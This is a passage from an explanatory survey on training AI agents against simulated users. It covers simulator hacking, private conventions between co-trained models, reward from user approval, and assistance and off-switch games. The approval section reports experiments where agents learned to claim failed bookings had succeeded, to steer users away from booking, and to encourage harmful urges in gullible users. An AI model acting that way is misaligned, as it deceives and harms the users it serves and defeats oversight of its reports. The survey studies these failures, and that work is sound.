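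A frequent tactic was to hold back a detail until a certain point in the conversation. Others were to ask for several related changes at once, or to change one's mind just before confirming. An agent trained mostly with users who reveal everything early would have had little practice handling any of these.

Sharma and colleagues had two human annotators check the validity of 100 conversations. The annotators mostly agreed with the automatic judge, which tended to be too strict about whether the user had supplied enough information. This makes it less likely that the agents failed because the tasks had become impossible. But the annotators judged whether a conversation was plausible, not how often real customers behave that way, so we can't tell whether one customer in ten or one in a million would expose a weakness the search finds.

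The weaknesses also differ between agents. Instructions that StressSim developed against the small model GPT-5.4 nano lowered Gemini 3.8 Flash's chance of four successes in a row from 32.0% to 18.4%, but had no measurable effect on GPT-5.6 Sol. A fixed set of difficult simulated users would therefore miss many problems, and developers would have to repeat the search whenever they changed the agent. Developers can use StressSim to help find failures before customers do, but not to estimate how often an agent will succeed with customers.

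Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulators, then having people attempt a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain to see whether the ranking holds. The number of conversations needed depends on how precisely the difference between agents must be measured. With success rates near 64%, measuring the difference between two agents to within 5 points at 95% confidence takes about 700 independent conversations with each, while measuring it to within 20 points takes about 45. A small test with people can therefore reveal a large sim-to-real gap, but it can't confirm an improvement of the size that most of these training methods report.

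## How can the agent earn reward without doing what the user wanted?

An agent trained with one simulated user may serve other users little better than before. It can even get worse at serving them while its reward keeps rising. The agent may come to depend on that simulator's habits. If the simulated user is also being trained, the two may settle on conventions that other users don't share. If the reward comes from the user's approval, the agent may win that approval without meeting the user's goal.

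### Depending on one simulator's habits

*Simulator hacking* means raising the reward by exploiting quirks of the simulated user rather than by serving users better. Zeng and colleagues tested for it by changing only the simulated user's temperature. If a model gives the phrase $u$ a probability of $P(u)$ at temperature 1, then at temperature $T$ it gives it

$$P_T(u)=\frac{P(u)^{1/T}}{\sum_v P(v)^{1/T}}$$

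At a temperature of 0.1, this raises every probability to the tenth power before rescaling, so the likeliest phrase nearly always wins. (Real models apply the formula to one token at a time.)

Our diner said "nothing fancy" in 60% of conversations where it wanted somewhere cheap and 30% where it wanted somewhere moderate. Suppose it has one alternative phrase in each case:

| Temperature | Says "nothing fancy" if it wants cheap | Says it if it wants moderate | Chance that "nothing fancy" means cheap |
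|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 60% | 30% | 67% |
| 0.1 | 98.3% | 0.02% | 99.98% |

When the simulated user runs at temperature 1.0, the agent needs to ask a follow-up question. At 0.1, it can book a cheap table without asking and will almost always be right. But if it keeps doing this with the more varied user at 1.0, it books in the wrong price range one time in three.

Zeng and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the user, once at each of these temperatures, without a warm start and on part of their data. They then tested both agents at many points in training, with DeepSeek-V3.2 and with GPT-4.1, which neither agent had met:

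| | Trained at temperature 0.1 | Trained at temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward | Higher, and rises faster | Lower |
| Tests with DeepSeek-V3.2 | Stay high | Stay stable |
| Shop tasks with GPT-4.1 | Peak around steps 600–700, then fall sharply | Stable or improving, and eventually better |

A developer who chose an agent by its training reward would have picked the one that did worse with GPT-4.1, and testing with the training simulator wouldn't have revealed the mistake.

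Zeng and colleagues suggest that the agent had found ways of phrasing its questions that drew extra hints or favourable answers from DeepSeek-V3.2, but they infer this from the scores and don't show a conversation in which it happens. The higher training reward is weak evidence, since a user who always puts things the same way is easier to understand. The later fall with GPT-4.1 is stronger evidence that something went wrong. But the agent may only have lost the ability to handle phrases it no longer encountered, as in the "nothing fancy" example, without extracting any hints. To help separate these explanations, one could put the agent's questions to both simulators and compare how much of the goal each one reveals.

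Simulated users sometimes reveal their hidden goal, and *EAU* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the faults that mislead training. If one question makes the simulated diner recite its whole goal, training will favour that question over a proper interview. Cai and colleagues point out that adjusting the reward afterwards can't restore the interaction the agent was supposed to practise.

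### Conventions that only two parties understand

If a fixed simulated user has habits the agent can exploit, one response is to train the user too, so that its habits keep changing. But if both receive the same reward for a correct booking, they benefit from any convention that lets them understand each other, even one that nobody else could follow.

Suppose $\sigma$ is a rule that swaps the user's words around, so that the user says "south" when it means north. If the agent adopts the same rule and takes "south" to mean north, the bookings come out exactly as before:

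$$J(\pi_U^{\sigma},\pi_\theta^{\sigma})=J(\pi_U,\pi_\theta)$$

Five area names can be matched to five areas in 120 ways, and all 120 codes, including English, earn the same reward. If each turn carries a penalty, a code can earn more reward than English, because the agent and the simulated user could agree on a single word for "cheap and in the north" and save a question.

Freezing the simulated user prevents it and the agent from changing the meaning of a word together. If the user always uses "north" to mean north, an agent that takes the word to mean south books the wrong restaurant. The agent can still adapt to the user's quirks.

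Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, showed how far such codes can differ from ordinary language when nothing ties them to it. One program saw an object, such as a dashed green square, and the other had to find out two of its attributes (colour, style or shape) in two rounds of questions and answers, using symbols that had no meaning at the start. Both earned 1 if the final guess was right and lost 10 if it was wrong. The researchers kept a fifth of the 64 possible objects out of training.

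| Symbols available to the questioner | Symbols available to the answerer | Answerer remembers the first round | Correct on training objects | Correct on new objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | yes | 100% | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | yes | 100% | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | no | 100% | 74.4% |

With 64 symbols each, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and used pairs of symbols as names for whole objects. This worked perfectly until the pair met an object without a name. In the last version, the answerer had few symbols and couldn't tell the rounds apart, so the pair had to develop consistent symbols for individual colours, styles and shapes. All three codes earned the same training reward, so the reward couldn't be used to tell which would work on new objects.

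### Early attempts to train both sides

Dialogue researchers ran into a related problem before neural networks became dominant. In *Learning Mixed Initiative Dialog Strategies By Using Reinforcement Learning On Both Conversants*, English and Heeman (2005) trained two programs to agree on five pieces of furniture for a room. Each had private preferences, such as wanting a lamp if there was a red couch. The reward went up with the quality of the selection and down with the length of the conversation.

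These programs couldn't invent words, because they chose from fixed acts such as proposing or rejecting an item. But they could still learn bad habits early in training, when each was responding to a partner that was also mostly untrained, and these habits tended to persist. English and Heeman therefore made the programs act mostly at random at first and reduced the randomness gradually. Even with one of the best reward settings, only 63% of the pairs reached the top score.

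They dealt with this by training ten pairs at a time and keeping the best. They also tested the trained system with hand-written partners it had never interacted with. The selections were almost as good as those of the hand-written pairs, though the conversations were generally longer.

In *Iterative Policy Learning in End-to-End Trainable Task-Oriented Neural Dialog Models*, Liu and Lane (2017) trained two neural networks, a restaurant agent and a simulated user, to imitate recorded dialogues. They then alternated RL between the two, updating one for 100 conversations while the other stayed fixed. The agent succeeded in 35.3% of simulated dialogues after imitation, about 50% when only the agent received RL, and 61% to 65% when both did. Some of the extra 11 to 14 points may have come from the simulated user becoming easier to serve. Liu and Lane didn't test the agents with people, so their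 results don't rule this out.

They also tried to prevent the two programs from developing private conventions. Templates turned both programs' choices into sentences, so each sentence had a fixed meaning. During tests, the user still chose its actions with some randomness, partly to stop the pair from "exploiting the game".

An agent that writes free-form language instead of using templates can drift away from human language. *Deal or No Deal?* (2017) describes negotiators that first learned from human negotiations and then trained to maximize their own goals. This made them better negotiators, but the paper leaves to future work how to make their language more varied without diverging from human language.

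### Training two language models together

The same negotiation task has since served as a test for language models. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *IB-RL*, had two models divide up books, hats and balls. Each model knew only how much it valued the items itself. It earned the value of what it received, or nothing if the two failed to agree. Some models trained with a fixed partner, while others trained in pairs in which both sides learned. The table shows how often the 9-billion-parameter models reached a deal:

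| Training | With its training partner | With GLM-5.2 | With DeepSeek V4 Pro | With a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed partner, Qwen-3.5-9B | 89.7% | 79.4% | 59.6% | 56.3% |
| Fixed partner, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 86.4% | 88.4% | 86.4% | 46.2% |
| Trained as a pair, first model | 97.4% | 94.8% | 98.4% | 71.9% |
| Trained as a pair, second model | 97.4% | 92.9% | 92.7% | 70.6% |

The model that trained with a fixed Qwen partner did 30 points worse with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which suggests that it had learned to deal with that particular partner. The model that trained with DeepSeek V4 Pro did no worse with GLM-5.2, so training with a fixed partner doesn't always have this effect. The jointly trained models did well with both DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, so any conventions they had developed didn't stop other models from understanding them.

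A model may fail to agree with its own copy because its negotiating style works badly against itself, even if it has learned no private convention. Wang, Cai and colleagues treat the fixed-partner models' low agreement with their own copies as evidence that these models had exploited their partners. But the jointly trained models also lost about 26 points when they faced their own copies, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had no training on the task, agreed with its copy only 75.3% of the time.

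The method includes several safeguards. Each model has its own reward, so neither earns anything for making the other's job easier. In about 30% of training rounds, one side practises with an older version of its partner, so a convention that only the latest version understands is less useful. In a second task, where the agent calls possible car buyers, the simulated customer earns reward for behaving realistically rather than for agreeing, so it gains nothing from a code that would make it easier to persuade.

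They also use a *language anchor*, a penalty for moving away from the model's starting version, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. In the textbook form of this penalty, with strength $\beta$, the best policy gives a message $y$ with reward $R(y)$ the probability

$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the starting model is a million times less likely to use a code word than a plain sentence, and the code word saves a turn, which is worth 0.1 in reward. With $\beta=0.02$, this advantage multiplies the code word's relative probability by $e^5\approx148$, but the code word remains thousands of times less likely than the sentence. If the advantage were 0.5, the factor would be $e^{25}$, about 72 billion, and the code word would become far more likely than the sentence. An anchor therefore prevents drift only when the gain in reward is small.

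A stronger anchor can reduce the reward the agent earns. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) proves that training with checkable rewards can't limit drift without also limiting the expected reward. In its experiments, copies of one model that trained on the same unfamiliar task with different random seeds became harder for each other to understand. These were reasoning tasks with no simulated user, so the paper supports a general tradeoff between drift and reward but doesn't show how quickly a dialogue agent would drift.

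### Winning the user's approval

Some designers use the simulated user's rating as the reward, so the agent can try to influence the rating. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) studied this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already received safety training. Simulated users gave its replies a thumbs up or down, and repeated rounds of training made well-rated replies more likely.

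In one set of conversations, a user wanted to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. The user tended to give bad feedback when told about the error. The agent learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if nothing had happened, or to cast doubt on the trip, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

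In another set, users told a therapy chatbot about harmful urges, such as a temptation to use drugs. Williams and colleagues made some users "gameable", meaning that these users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them. Their backgrounds suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The other users seemed independent and preferred sound advice. When only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage those users and still behaved appropriately with the rest.

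Such a small share is enough because the agent can tell the users apart. Suppose encouragement gains $a$ with a gameable user and loses $b$ with anyone else, and a share $f$ of users are gameable. The change in average reward is

$$\underbrace{fa-(1-f)b}_{\text{encourage everyone}}\qquad\text{or}\qquad\underbrace{fa}_{\text{encourage only gameable users}}$$

With $f=0.02$ and $a=b=1$, encouraging everyone loses 0.96, while encouraging only gameable users gains 0.02. If the share of gameable users is smaller, the gain is smaller and slower to learn, but encouraging them still earns more reward than giving them sound advice. The agent can single them out by adapting to what each user reveals, the same ability that lets a good agent find cheap restaurants for one diner and expensive ones for another.

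Williams and colleagues tried two ways to prevent this behaviour. Mixing in examples from safety datasets had little effect, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Having GPT-4o-mini filter out harmful conversations before each round of training worked better in some settings. In the booking conversations, it stopped the agent from lying about success, but the agent then learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect. After training, the models often scored no worse on standard tests for toxicity and *sycophancy* (telling users what they want to hear), and those trained with the added safety data sometimes scored better.

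The researchers built these users to give exploitable feedback, so the experiments don't show how often real users would give it. Conversations lasted only one or two turns, and training on longer ones was unstable. Larger models, up to the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, also learned the harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues cite a study from the same period by Wen and others, in which models trained on human annotators' judgements learned to mislead the annotators about whether answers were correct.

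In Wang, Cai and colleagues' car-sales experiment (2026), the agent's reward depended mostly on whether the customer agreed to a follow-up on the messaging service WeChat. Among the 9-billion-parameter agents, the hallucination rate (how often an agent made things up) was 2.5% after imitation and between 8.5% and 13.5% after RL. The experiment doesn't show that the false claims won customers over. But a reward that depends on consent does little to discourage false claims that help to secure it, unless another part of the reward penalizes them.

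### What checking the final result prevents

If the reward comes from comparing the final database with a fixed hidden goal, the agent can't raise it by manipulating the user's opinion. An agent that lies about a booking gets no reward for the user's thanks. If it talks our diner into eating in the south, the conversation scores 0 because the goal still specifies the north.

Grading the agent by comparing the final database with a target removes the incentive to deceive the user, but doesn't create an incentive to be honest. Suppose the booking tool fails every time. If the target database contains a booking, the agent scores 0 whether it admits the failure or lies about it. If the designer anticipated the failure and made an unchanged database the target, both responses score 1. To reward honesty, the designer must also check what the agent tells the user.

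Checking the final result doesn't prevent simulator hacking either. Zeng and colleagues used a reward based on the database, and their agent still got worse with GPT-4.1. The check covers what the agent did in the end, but not how it learned what the user wanted. A booking would pass whether the agent asked good questions, got the simulator to leak its goal, used a phrase that means "cheap" only to this simulator, or shared a private code with it.

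### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Zeng and colleagues' experiment directly supports varying the user's wording, and raising the temperature takes almost no effort. But a higher temperature only makes a model use its existing range of phrases more evenly. It doesn't add phrases that the model would never use, or change how readily the simulated user cooperates. Zeng and colleagues also suggest varied personas, random interruptions and several different models as users, but they didn't test these.

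Using several models as the customer helped little in the car-sales experiment. After imitation, the 9-billion-parameter agent had a success rate of 62.8% with new customers. RL with DeepSeek V4 Pro as the customer raised this to 84.6%, while RL with a pool of three models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, raised it only to 64.2%. Joint training reached 89.6%. One possible reason for the pool's poor result is that GRPO compares a group of attempts at the same task. If different models play the customer in those attempts, some of the difference in reward reflects which model the agent got. Using the same model for every attempt in a group, and changing models between groups, would avoid this. More simulators are therefore not always better, but one experiment can't rule out a better way of combining them.

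Cai and colleagues try to prevent leaks by using explicit rules to control what the simulated user reveals and when. These rules determine the user's behavior with probability $\epsilon$, and a language model does so the rest of the time. A coding agent reads the training logs and can change the rules, the value of $\epsilon$, the language model's instructions, the rewards and the training settings while training continues. Overall scores on their benchmarks were about 15% higher than those of the best earlier RL method, but so much changes at once that this doesn't show how much the rule-based user contributed. The rule-based user is also completely predictable, and predictability seemed to cause trouble at low temperature, so mixing in the language model and revising the rules are important.

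Suh and colleagues suggest starting each simulated conversation partway through a real one and continuing for only a few turns. This gives the simulator less time to drift into situations it handles badly, and the agent less time to exploit them. But it also gives the agent less practice at planning. For example, a conversation in which a diner mentions the party size early and needs it confirmed six turns later wouldn't fit in so few turns.

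Testing the agent with simulators that weren't used in training can detect simulator hacking, as testing with GPT-4.1 did here, but it doesn't prevent it. *MIMESIS* broadens the test by using nine such simulators, but this would still miss hacking that exploits a habit all language models share and people lack.

A held-out simulator also makes *early stopping* possible, which means keeping the version of the agent from before its scores with that simulator began to fall. In Zeng and colleagues' low-temperature run, that would have been the version from around step 600 or 700. Developers couldn't have identified it from the training reward. It's unclear whether it would have matched the agent trained at temperature 1.0, which remained stable or kept improving. Developers who choose a version this way should use another simulator, or people, for the final test. The score they used to choose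 the version will tend to overstate how good it is, because they picked the version for that high score.

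## Does this training make an agent pursue whatever its user wants?

If an agent does well with simulators it never trained with, and with people too, it is tempting to say that it pursues whatever its user wants. That could mean three different things:

- The agent infers goals of the kind it trained on. After practising with diners who differ in price and area, it finds out which price and area a new diner has in mind.
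- The agent defers when it is unsure. If it can't tell whether the diner would accept a table outdoors, it checks before booking one.
- The agent aims at the user's goal as such. It would try to help a diner whose request resembles nothing in its training, and it would keep helping if the diner's plans changed.

A high training reward is good evidence that an agent infers what its user wants, as long as the goals vary. An agent that only wants cheap tables in the north fails with fourteen of our fifteen kinds of diner. The reward is evidence that the agent defers to its user only if training includes situations where checking with the user raises the reward. Checking rarely did so in Bao and colleagues' shop tasks, and their trained agent usually went ahead without hearing the customer's "yes".

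The training reward can't show that the agent aims at the user's goal as such. The expected return $J(\theta)$ is an average over conversations that can arise with the training goals. Suppose two policies, with parameters $\theta$ and $\theta'$, give every action the same probability at every point in those conversations. Then for every training goal $g$

$$p_\theta(\tau\mid g)=p_{\theta'}(\tau\mid g),\qquad\text{so}\qquad J(\theta)=J(\theta')$$

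If a diner asks for a step-free entrance, one of these agents might try to find a restaurant that has one, while the other ignores the request and books a cheap table. Both agents earn the same reward in training if no training goal involves entrances.

### Helping someone whose goal is hidden

Theoretical work has studied what an ideal assistant would do when it doesn't know the goal. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) defines a *hidden-goal Markov decision process*, in which a person picks one goal from a finite set, such as a dish to cook or a computer folder to open. The assistant, which sees everything except the goal, then takes turns acting with the person and may choose to do nothing on its turn.

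The model consists of the possible states and goals, the actions available to the person and the assistant, a transition function, a reward function, the person's policy $\pi(a\mid s,g)$, and the probabilities of each starting state and goal. The assistant tries to maximize the total reward, measured from the person's point of view. This is close to the training set-up described at the start, where the simulated user takes the person's place. The person's policy can be poor, so the model also covers users who make mistakes. The goal must be one of the possible goals, and it stays the same for the whole episode.

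Fern and colleagues prove that deciding whether an assistant can reach a given expected reward is PSPACE-complete, even if every action has a predictable effect. Such problems probably have no fast general solution. The proof uses an artificial case in which the person's actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to help.

The problem becomes much easier if the person acts sensibly, accepts any help that suits the goal, and loses nothing by ignoring the rest. A simple assistant that looks only one step ahead then does nearly as well as one that knows the goal. Its expected shortfall is no larger than the entropy of the goal distribution, a measure of how uncertain the goal was at the start. In tests with people playing two computer games, assistants based on the general model substantially reduced the players' work. A restaurant agent is in this easier position when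 it only suggests places the diner can decline, but not once it can make bookings that cost money to cancel.

### When the person can teach

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat the person as a second player. Their game is the original form of what researchers now call an *assistance game*. A goal is drawn at the start, and only the human sees it. At each step $t$, the human and the robot both see the state $s_t$ and choose actions $a^H_t$ and $a^R_t$. Both then receive the same reward, and they try to maximize

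$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t R(s_t,a^H_t,a^R_t;g)\Big]$$

The robot always aims to get reward for this human, and it uses what it learns about the goal $g$ to do so. (The paper writes the goal as $\theta$, but here $\theta$ already stands for the agent's parameters.) This differs from copying the human's desires. If a person wants coffee in the morning, the robot should make some, but the paper adds that "we don't want the robot to want coffee!"

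Because the reward is shared, the human has a reason to teach. In one example, the human first makes two office supplies while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose each paperclip is worth 0.49 to the human and each staple 0.51:

| The human makes | Value | The robot then makes | Value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
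| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

Someone working alone would make two staples, but when the robot is watching, it is worth giving up 0.02 to show that the preference is slight. The robot also has to know that people teach this way, or it will misread the demonstration. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) uses the example of a robot helping to build one of two block shapes. It emphasizes that what a robot should conclude from an action depends on the human's entire policy, including what the human would have done with another goal. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues found a much faster way to solve such games. In their solutions to larger problems, the human taught and the robot interpreted the human's actions as teaching.

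These solutions assume that someone can choose both sides' policies, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call "clearly infeasible in reality". A frozen simulated user doesn't adapt its teaching to the agent, so training against one is closer to Fern and colleagues' model. Training both sides restores the incentive to teach, but it also restores the risk that they develop private conventions.

In 2020 Rohin Shah and colleagues compared assistance with *reward learning*, where a system first learns what people want and then acts on what it learned. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that if learning has to stop before the action starts, the robot can do no better than maximize the average of the rewards it still considers possible. If our diner might want either the north or the south, such a system has to pick one. An assistant that acts and learns in the same conversation can look up both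 and, when the choice matters, ask which one the diner wants.

### Why uncertainty can be a reason to defer

Suppose an agent is considering an action that is worth +1 to the user with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. Acting immediately is worth 0.2 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. The agent could also propose the action and go ahead only if the user agrees. If the user gives the wrong answer with probability $e$, this is worth

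$$0.6(1-e)-0.4e=0.6-e$$

Asking beats acting as long as $e$ is below 0.4. The agent asks because the user's answer is informative, so it doesn't need any special respect for the user's authority to prefer asking.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, apply this argument to a robot that can act, switch itself off, or wait and let a human switch it off. If the action is worth $U$ to the human, and the human allows it with probability $\pi^H(U)$, the robot's incentive to wait is

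$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}[\pi^H(U)\,U]-\max\{\mathbb{E}[U],0\}$$

In the example above, with $e=0.1$, this is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. If the human always decides correctly, the incentive is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either way. If the human's decision has nothing to do with $U$, waiting never helps. If the human decides by coin flip in the example, waiting is worth 0.1 and acting is worth 0.2. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any belief and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

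The incentive weakens as the agent becomes more confident. If the action is good with probability $p$ (at least one half), acting is worth $2p-1$ and asking is worth $p-e$:

| Agent's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of asking | Agent asks if the user's error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.60 − e | 40% |
| 80% | 0.60 | 0.80 − e | 20% |
| 95% | 0.90 | 0.95 − e | 5% |
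| 99% | 0.98 | 0.99 − e | 1% |

An agent that is completely certain of what its user wants defers only to a user who never makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that it can be reasonable not to defer. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

But the agent's confidence may be misplaced. Suppose a flawed model makes the agent 99% confident in actions that are good only 60% of the time, and the user errs 5% of the time. The agent calculates an expected value of 0.98 for acting and 0.94 for asking, so it acts. The true values are 0.20 and 0.55. It makes a similar mistake if it greatly overestimates how often the user is wrong. Ryan Carey raised this objection about misspecified models in 2018. The objection is serious because the safeguard fails when the agent most needs correcting.

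One reply is to give the agent a broad range of possible goals and make it allow for errors in its own model. But designers can't easily tell whether the range is broad enough, and an agent that doubts everything will ask about everything, which is also a drawback. Another reply is to require confirmation for certain actions however confident the agent is, as τ-bench's shop policy does. This doesn't require estimating probabilities, but τ-bench's reward check doesn't penalize an agent for skipping the confirmation.

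Another limitation is that the theoretical argument is about an agent that holds beliefs and compares expected values, while RL rewards only behaviour, which many internal procedures can produce. One agent might check before a refund because it is unsure, and another because it has learned to check before refunds. They would behave differently when a new kind of decision came up. More varied training makes a habit of checking only before refunds less likely to succeed, but it can't include every kind of decision.

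Besides asking or acting, an agent can keep several possible goals achievable. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) studies an assistant that doesn't learn the true goal until later, and finds that its best policy balances expected reward now against the ability to pursue a range of possible goals later. For our diner, the agent might book a table that can be cancelled for free.

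*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) compares two assistants in puzzles with doors and keys. The first minimizes the expected cost over all likely goals, while the second picks a likely goal at random and pursues it. When the quickest route to the most likely goal would have cut off another goal, the first assistant kept both reachable. But in a puzzle where the goal inferences were wrong, the first assistant failed, while the second sometimes helped.

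### Building a house that only the user can see

Early experiments with assistance games were small. Several, including one that Mark Woodward and colleagues released in 2019, used a simple grid world with around ten possible goals or fewer, such as collecting lemons or gemstones. A planner or a program trained by RL often played the human. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues set out to test the idea on a much larger problem.

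The experiment used a version of Minecraft. The human sees a blueprint of a house, but the assistant sees only the blocks and the human's actions. Both can move, place blocks and break them in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, with over 20,000 possible actions. The pair gains 1 point for each correct placement or removal and loses 1 point for each wrong one. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible goals.

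The researchers first tried PPO, and a program that had learned to imitate human builders played the human. The table shows the results on houses that weren't used in training:

| Assistant | House completed | Human's actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

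An assistant trained with PPO could build a house it was shown, but it hardly helped when the house was hidden. Early in training, most blocks it placed were wrong, so it learned to place few or none. The best version received extra training signals and was rewarded only for its own blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this reward could be dangerous, because an assistant might stop the human from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

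AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. Its neural network reads the history $h$ and makes four predictions: which actions look promising, how much reward will follow, what the human will do next, and which block the human wants at each position. During training it learns that last prediction from the true blueprint, which is privileged information. The assistant then uses *Monte Carlo tree search*, which tries out many possible continuations in simulation before choosing an action. It scores each imagined step by averaging over the houses the human might want:

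$$\hat R(h,a^H,a^R)=\sum_g R(s,a^H,a^R;g)\,\hat p(g\mid h')$$

where $h'$ is the history after both actions. This is an explicit belief over goals, as the theory assumes.

Switching off the search after training made no difference, so the network had already learned to act without it. In a separate comparison, an assistant built 25.2% of the house with memory and nothing useful without it, which suggests that its help depended on what it had seen the human do.

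The choice of simulated human mattered as well. Laidlaw and colleagues tried eight, some trained purely to build well, some trained to imitate 18 recorded sessions with five people, and some that combined imitation with search:

| Builder | House completed after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Trained by PPO to build well | 96% | 100% |
| Imitates people | 17% | 71% |
| Imitates people and searches | 44% | 91% |
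| Real people | 42% | 95% |

Assistants trained with the two purely reward-driven builders did worst when tested with all eight builders. Those trained with the combined builders did best overall, so the researchers used one, AssistanceZero, in a study with 16 people. After a practice build, each participant built a house alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained by imitation, and with a human expert, in varying order. Participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 on a 5-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

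The assistant's responses to corrections impressed participants. When it built a wall too high and the person removed a block or two, it removed the rest of the extra blocks. This is strong evidence that training can teach an assistant to infer a goal it hasn't seen before and to revise its guess when a person corrects it. But all the goals were houses from the same collection. An assistant that had learned only what houses tend to look like could do equally well and still be useless to someone building a maze.

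Laidlaw and colleagues suggest applying the idea to language models much as Qian and colleagues' UserRL and similar projects do. But those projects adjust the agent's policy directly, without a separate goal predictor or a search, so we can't infer from the Minecraft results how well their agents represent what users want.

### Goals that training left out

An agent that follows Bayes' rule can never come to believe in a goal it initially gave zero probability, because the rule updates by multiplication and zero times anything is zero. It may also become confident in something false. Suppose an agent considers only two goals, a cheap restaurant and a moderately priced one, and thinks them equally likely. The diner asks, "Are there steps at the door?" Under the agent's model, someone who wants a cheap place would say this 0.1% of the time, and someone who wants a moderately priced one would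 say it 0.01% of the time. The agent is now 91% sure that the diner wants somewhere cheap, although the question had nothing to do with price.

Adding a third possibility, "something else", would help. Suppose the agent gives it a 5% chance at the start, splits the rest equally between the two prices, and expects a diner who wants something else to ask about steps 2% of the time. After the diner asks about steps, the probability of "something else" is about 66%, which gives the agent a good reason to ask what the diner needs.

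A language model isn't limited to its RL tasks in this strict way. Its earlier training text covered wheelchairs and restaurant entrances, so it may respond sensibly to a need that no RL training goal included. But that ability comes mostly from earlier training, and the reward does nothing to preserve it if the RL tasks never require it. One test would be to remove a whole type of requirement, such as accessibility, from the training goals and compare how agents handle it before and after RL. New combinations of familiar prices and areas would be a much weaker test.

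The assistant in *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) doesn't need a list of goals. It tries to increase a person's *empowerment*, or ability to control their surroundings, whatever they want to do. A restaurant agent based on this idea might keep a booking easy to change. It would still need to learn about the steps before it could choose the right restaurant.

### Goals that change

A belief over fixed goals also fails when users change their minds. An agent that is certain its diner wants the north can't respond correctly to "actually, make it the south". *NOPA* (2023), which models a home assistant, includes a probability $p(g'\mid s,g,a,s')$ that the goal changes from $g$ to $g'$ after the helper's action $a$. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the diner has switched to the south. A diner who wants the south says this sentence 30% of the time, and one who wants the north says it by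 mistake 0.1% of the time. On hearing it, the agent raises its belief in the south from 0 to 86%.

Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, tested how well language models cope with such changes. They took problems that already had an automatic check and turned each into a conversation that ends with the original problem. In the earlier turns, the user could reveal a new detail, revise an old one, or switch to a related task. For example, a user might mention being vegan, change New York to Brooklyn, or go from finding a restaurant to booking it. Each kind of change happened twice. The table shows the percentage of problems solved when the user stated everything at once and when the request changed:

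| Model | School mathematics | Database queries | Web search | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.0 → 80.5 | 80 → 71 | 65 → 57 | 86 → 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0 → 82.0 | 75 → 72 | 51 → 40 | 86 → 84 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 68 | 55 → 52 | 86 → 72 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 → 78.5 | 76 → 53 | 36 → 15 | 76 → 76 |

Three other models fell to 0% on software repair. Tack and colleagues found that several models, including GPT-5.1, ran out of tool calls, so those scores don't show that the models misunderstood the user.

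Accuracy fell most when the user switched tasks. On the mathematics problems, GPT-5.5 still solved 96.0% when the user only revealed details and 97.0% when the user only revised them, but 87.5% when the user switched tasks. A diner who changes from the north to the south may therefore be fairly easy to follow. It is harder to carry the right details from one task to the next and drop the rest.

Some of the errors came from losing track of the goal. When the researchers asked GPT-5.1 after each turn what the user currently wanted, it was right 96% of the time with two revisions and 82% with two switches. But an agent can know what its user wants and still be distracted by what the user wanted earlier. On database queries with task switches, GPT-5.5 solved 65%. Restating the user's current request at every turn raised this to 75%, still below the 80% it solved when it got the whole request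 at once.

The simulated users in this study mostly followed a script, and the check covered only the final turn. Tack and colleagues didn't train any models, so whether hidden-goal training would help is still unknown. Developers could also use this method to produce training tasks, since each conversation ends with a checkable answer.

### Users who haven't decided

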